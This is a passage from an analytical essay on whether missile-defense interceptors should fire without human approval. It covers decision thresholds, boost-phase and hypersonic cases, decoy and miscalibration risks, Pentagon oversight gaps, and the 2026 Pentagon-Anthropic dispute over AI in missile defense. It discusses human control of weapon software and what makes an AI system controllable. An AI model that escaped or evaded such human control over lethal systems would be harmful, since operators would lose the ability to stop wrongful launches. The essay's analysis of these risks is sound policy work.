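Suppose *p* = 0.5, *C* = *L*/10, and a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing the city. If one interceptor launch in 1,000 would start such a war, *S* equals *L*/10 and the threshold doubles from 0.17 to 0.33. If one in 200 would, the threshold reaches 1, and the defense should not fire even when it is certain of the threat.

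Nobody knows the real probability, and it is presumably much lower when Washington and Moscow are talking. A call to Moscow could lower it further. Homeland defense often has several minutes for such a call, which is a strong reason to keep requiring a person's permission to fire at each threat.

### The case for automatic release

Boost-phase defense has the strongest practical need for automatic fire. Even a 30-second pause for a careful check can make the shot impossible or more than double the number of interceptors needed in orbit.

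In a large attack, a crew may have only a few seconds to decide on each missile, and at that speed people will mostly approve what the software recommends. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but even its proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the requirement.

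The group considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Losing contact matters most for interceptors in orbit, which have no crew aboard, whereas a Patriot battery that loses its link to headquarters still has an officer at the console.

The case is weaker for hypersonic gliders. Apart from returning spacecraft, few friendly objects fly at 40 kilometers and several times the speed of sound, so *C* is often low. But in the earlier example the radar had the glider in view for about six minutes, long enough for a person to approve the engagement once. The difficulty is that the software needs a new firing solution when the glider turns. If the first approval covers the glider itself, the software can recalculate and launch without asking again, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

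Commanders can use the same approach against a large attack. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An officer could therefore approve engaging 12 missiles in one raid with a single decision, and the software could divide the interceptors among them. The officer could not approve engaging every future ballistic missile, because that is a general class of target. Approving a raid as a group takes much less time than approving each missile, and a person still judges whether an attack is really happening. Group approval does little to protect a friendly aircraft flying in the middle of the raid.

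### The case against

Software can repeat a mistake very quickly. If an enemy builds a decoy that meets the criteria for automatic fire, a battery with 32 interceptors that fires two at each target will be empty after 16 decoys. An operator who approved each shot might notice after the first few that the objects were behaving strangely. An enemy that can put false tracks on the network does not need to build decoys.

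The rule also depends on an accurate value of *q*. Suppose the software reports a 95 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, but such reports are right only 60 percent of the time. With *p* = 0.9 and *C* = 3*L*, firing appears to have an average net benefit of 0.71*L* but actually causes an average net harm of 0.66*L*.

Errors like this become harder to find if engineers replace written rules with machine learning. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace why the software made a choice. A program trained on data can be confidently wrong when conditions differ from its training, and the operator may get no warning. The group's paper covers all kinds of weapons, and air defense is a more restricted setting than ground combat. But jamming, unusual weather and new missiles could still create conditions the program wasn't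 trained on.

Better testing could reduce the problem, but the Pentagon's oversight is limited. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that promotes the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions as of February. The ten projects included target identification and decision support, but KJZZ does not name any missile defenses among them, so the findings are a general warning.

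A mistake in boost-phase defense would be especially hard to undo. An operator can switch off a Patriot launcher and investigate, but a volley fired from orbit over a nuclear power may already have hit its target before anyone understands the error. Boost-phase defense therefore has the greatest need for automatic fire, yet it is also among the systems where a wrongful launch would do the most harm. A country that cannot accept that risk would have to buy enough interceptors to allow time for a decision, or give up defending against the fastest-burning missiles.

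### What officials have said

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. That approach resembles the decision rule above, but it is not yet clear which level would apply to interceptors in orbit. Michael would have a say because, as undersecretary for research and engineering, he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

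Other Pentagon statements differ on how much control humans will keep. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document describes future AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

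Patriot's automatic mode contradicts that reply unless the official was excluding older, rule-based software. The doctrine is also about choosing targets to attack, so it does not settle who approves an intercept.

### Missile defense in the Anthropic dispute

Missile defense also came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models directly in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Michael said the dispute followed a debate over how to use AI in Golden Dome, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper.

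In early December 2025, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and its models could stop them. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, but sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had made an offer on missile defense.

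The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a defense official's account of a similar exchange in January about an intercontinental missile. In the official's version, Amodei in effect told the Pentagon to call the company. Anthropic called the account "patently false", according to *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a god complex*. A company spokesperson told NBC News that every version of Anthropic's proposed contract would have let its models support missile defense (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*).

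The accounts of Amodei's answers come from unnamed people on one side of a contract fight, so they are weak evidence of what he said. The contract language would be better evidence because it would show whether missile defense was ever in dispute. Nothing in these reports shows that Claude had a role in fire control for any missile defense system.

If the military came to depend on a company's model to intercept missiles, the company would have to give any permission before an attack, just as allied governments agree on their rules of engagement in advance. The president's June memorandum goes further by ordering agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also requires such systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An orbiting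 interceptor that fires without human approval could meet that definition only if someone had the time and the means to stop it.
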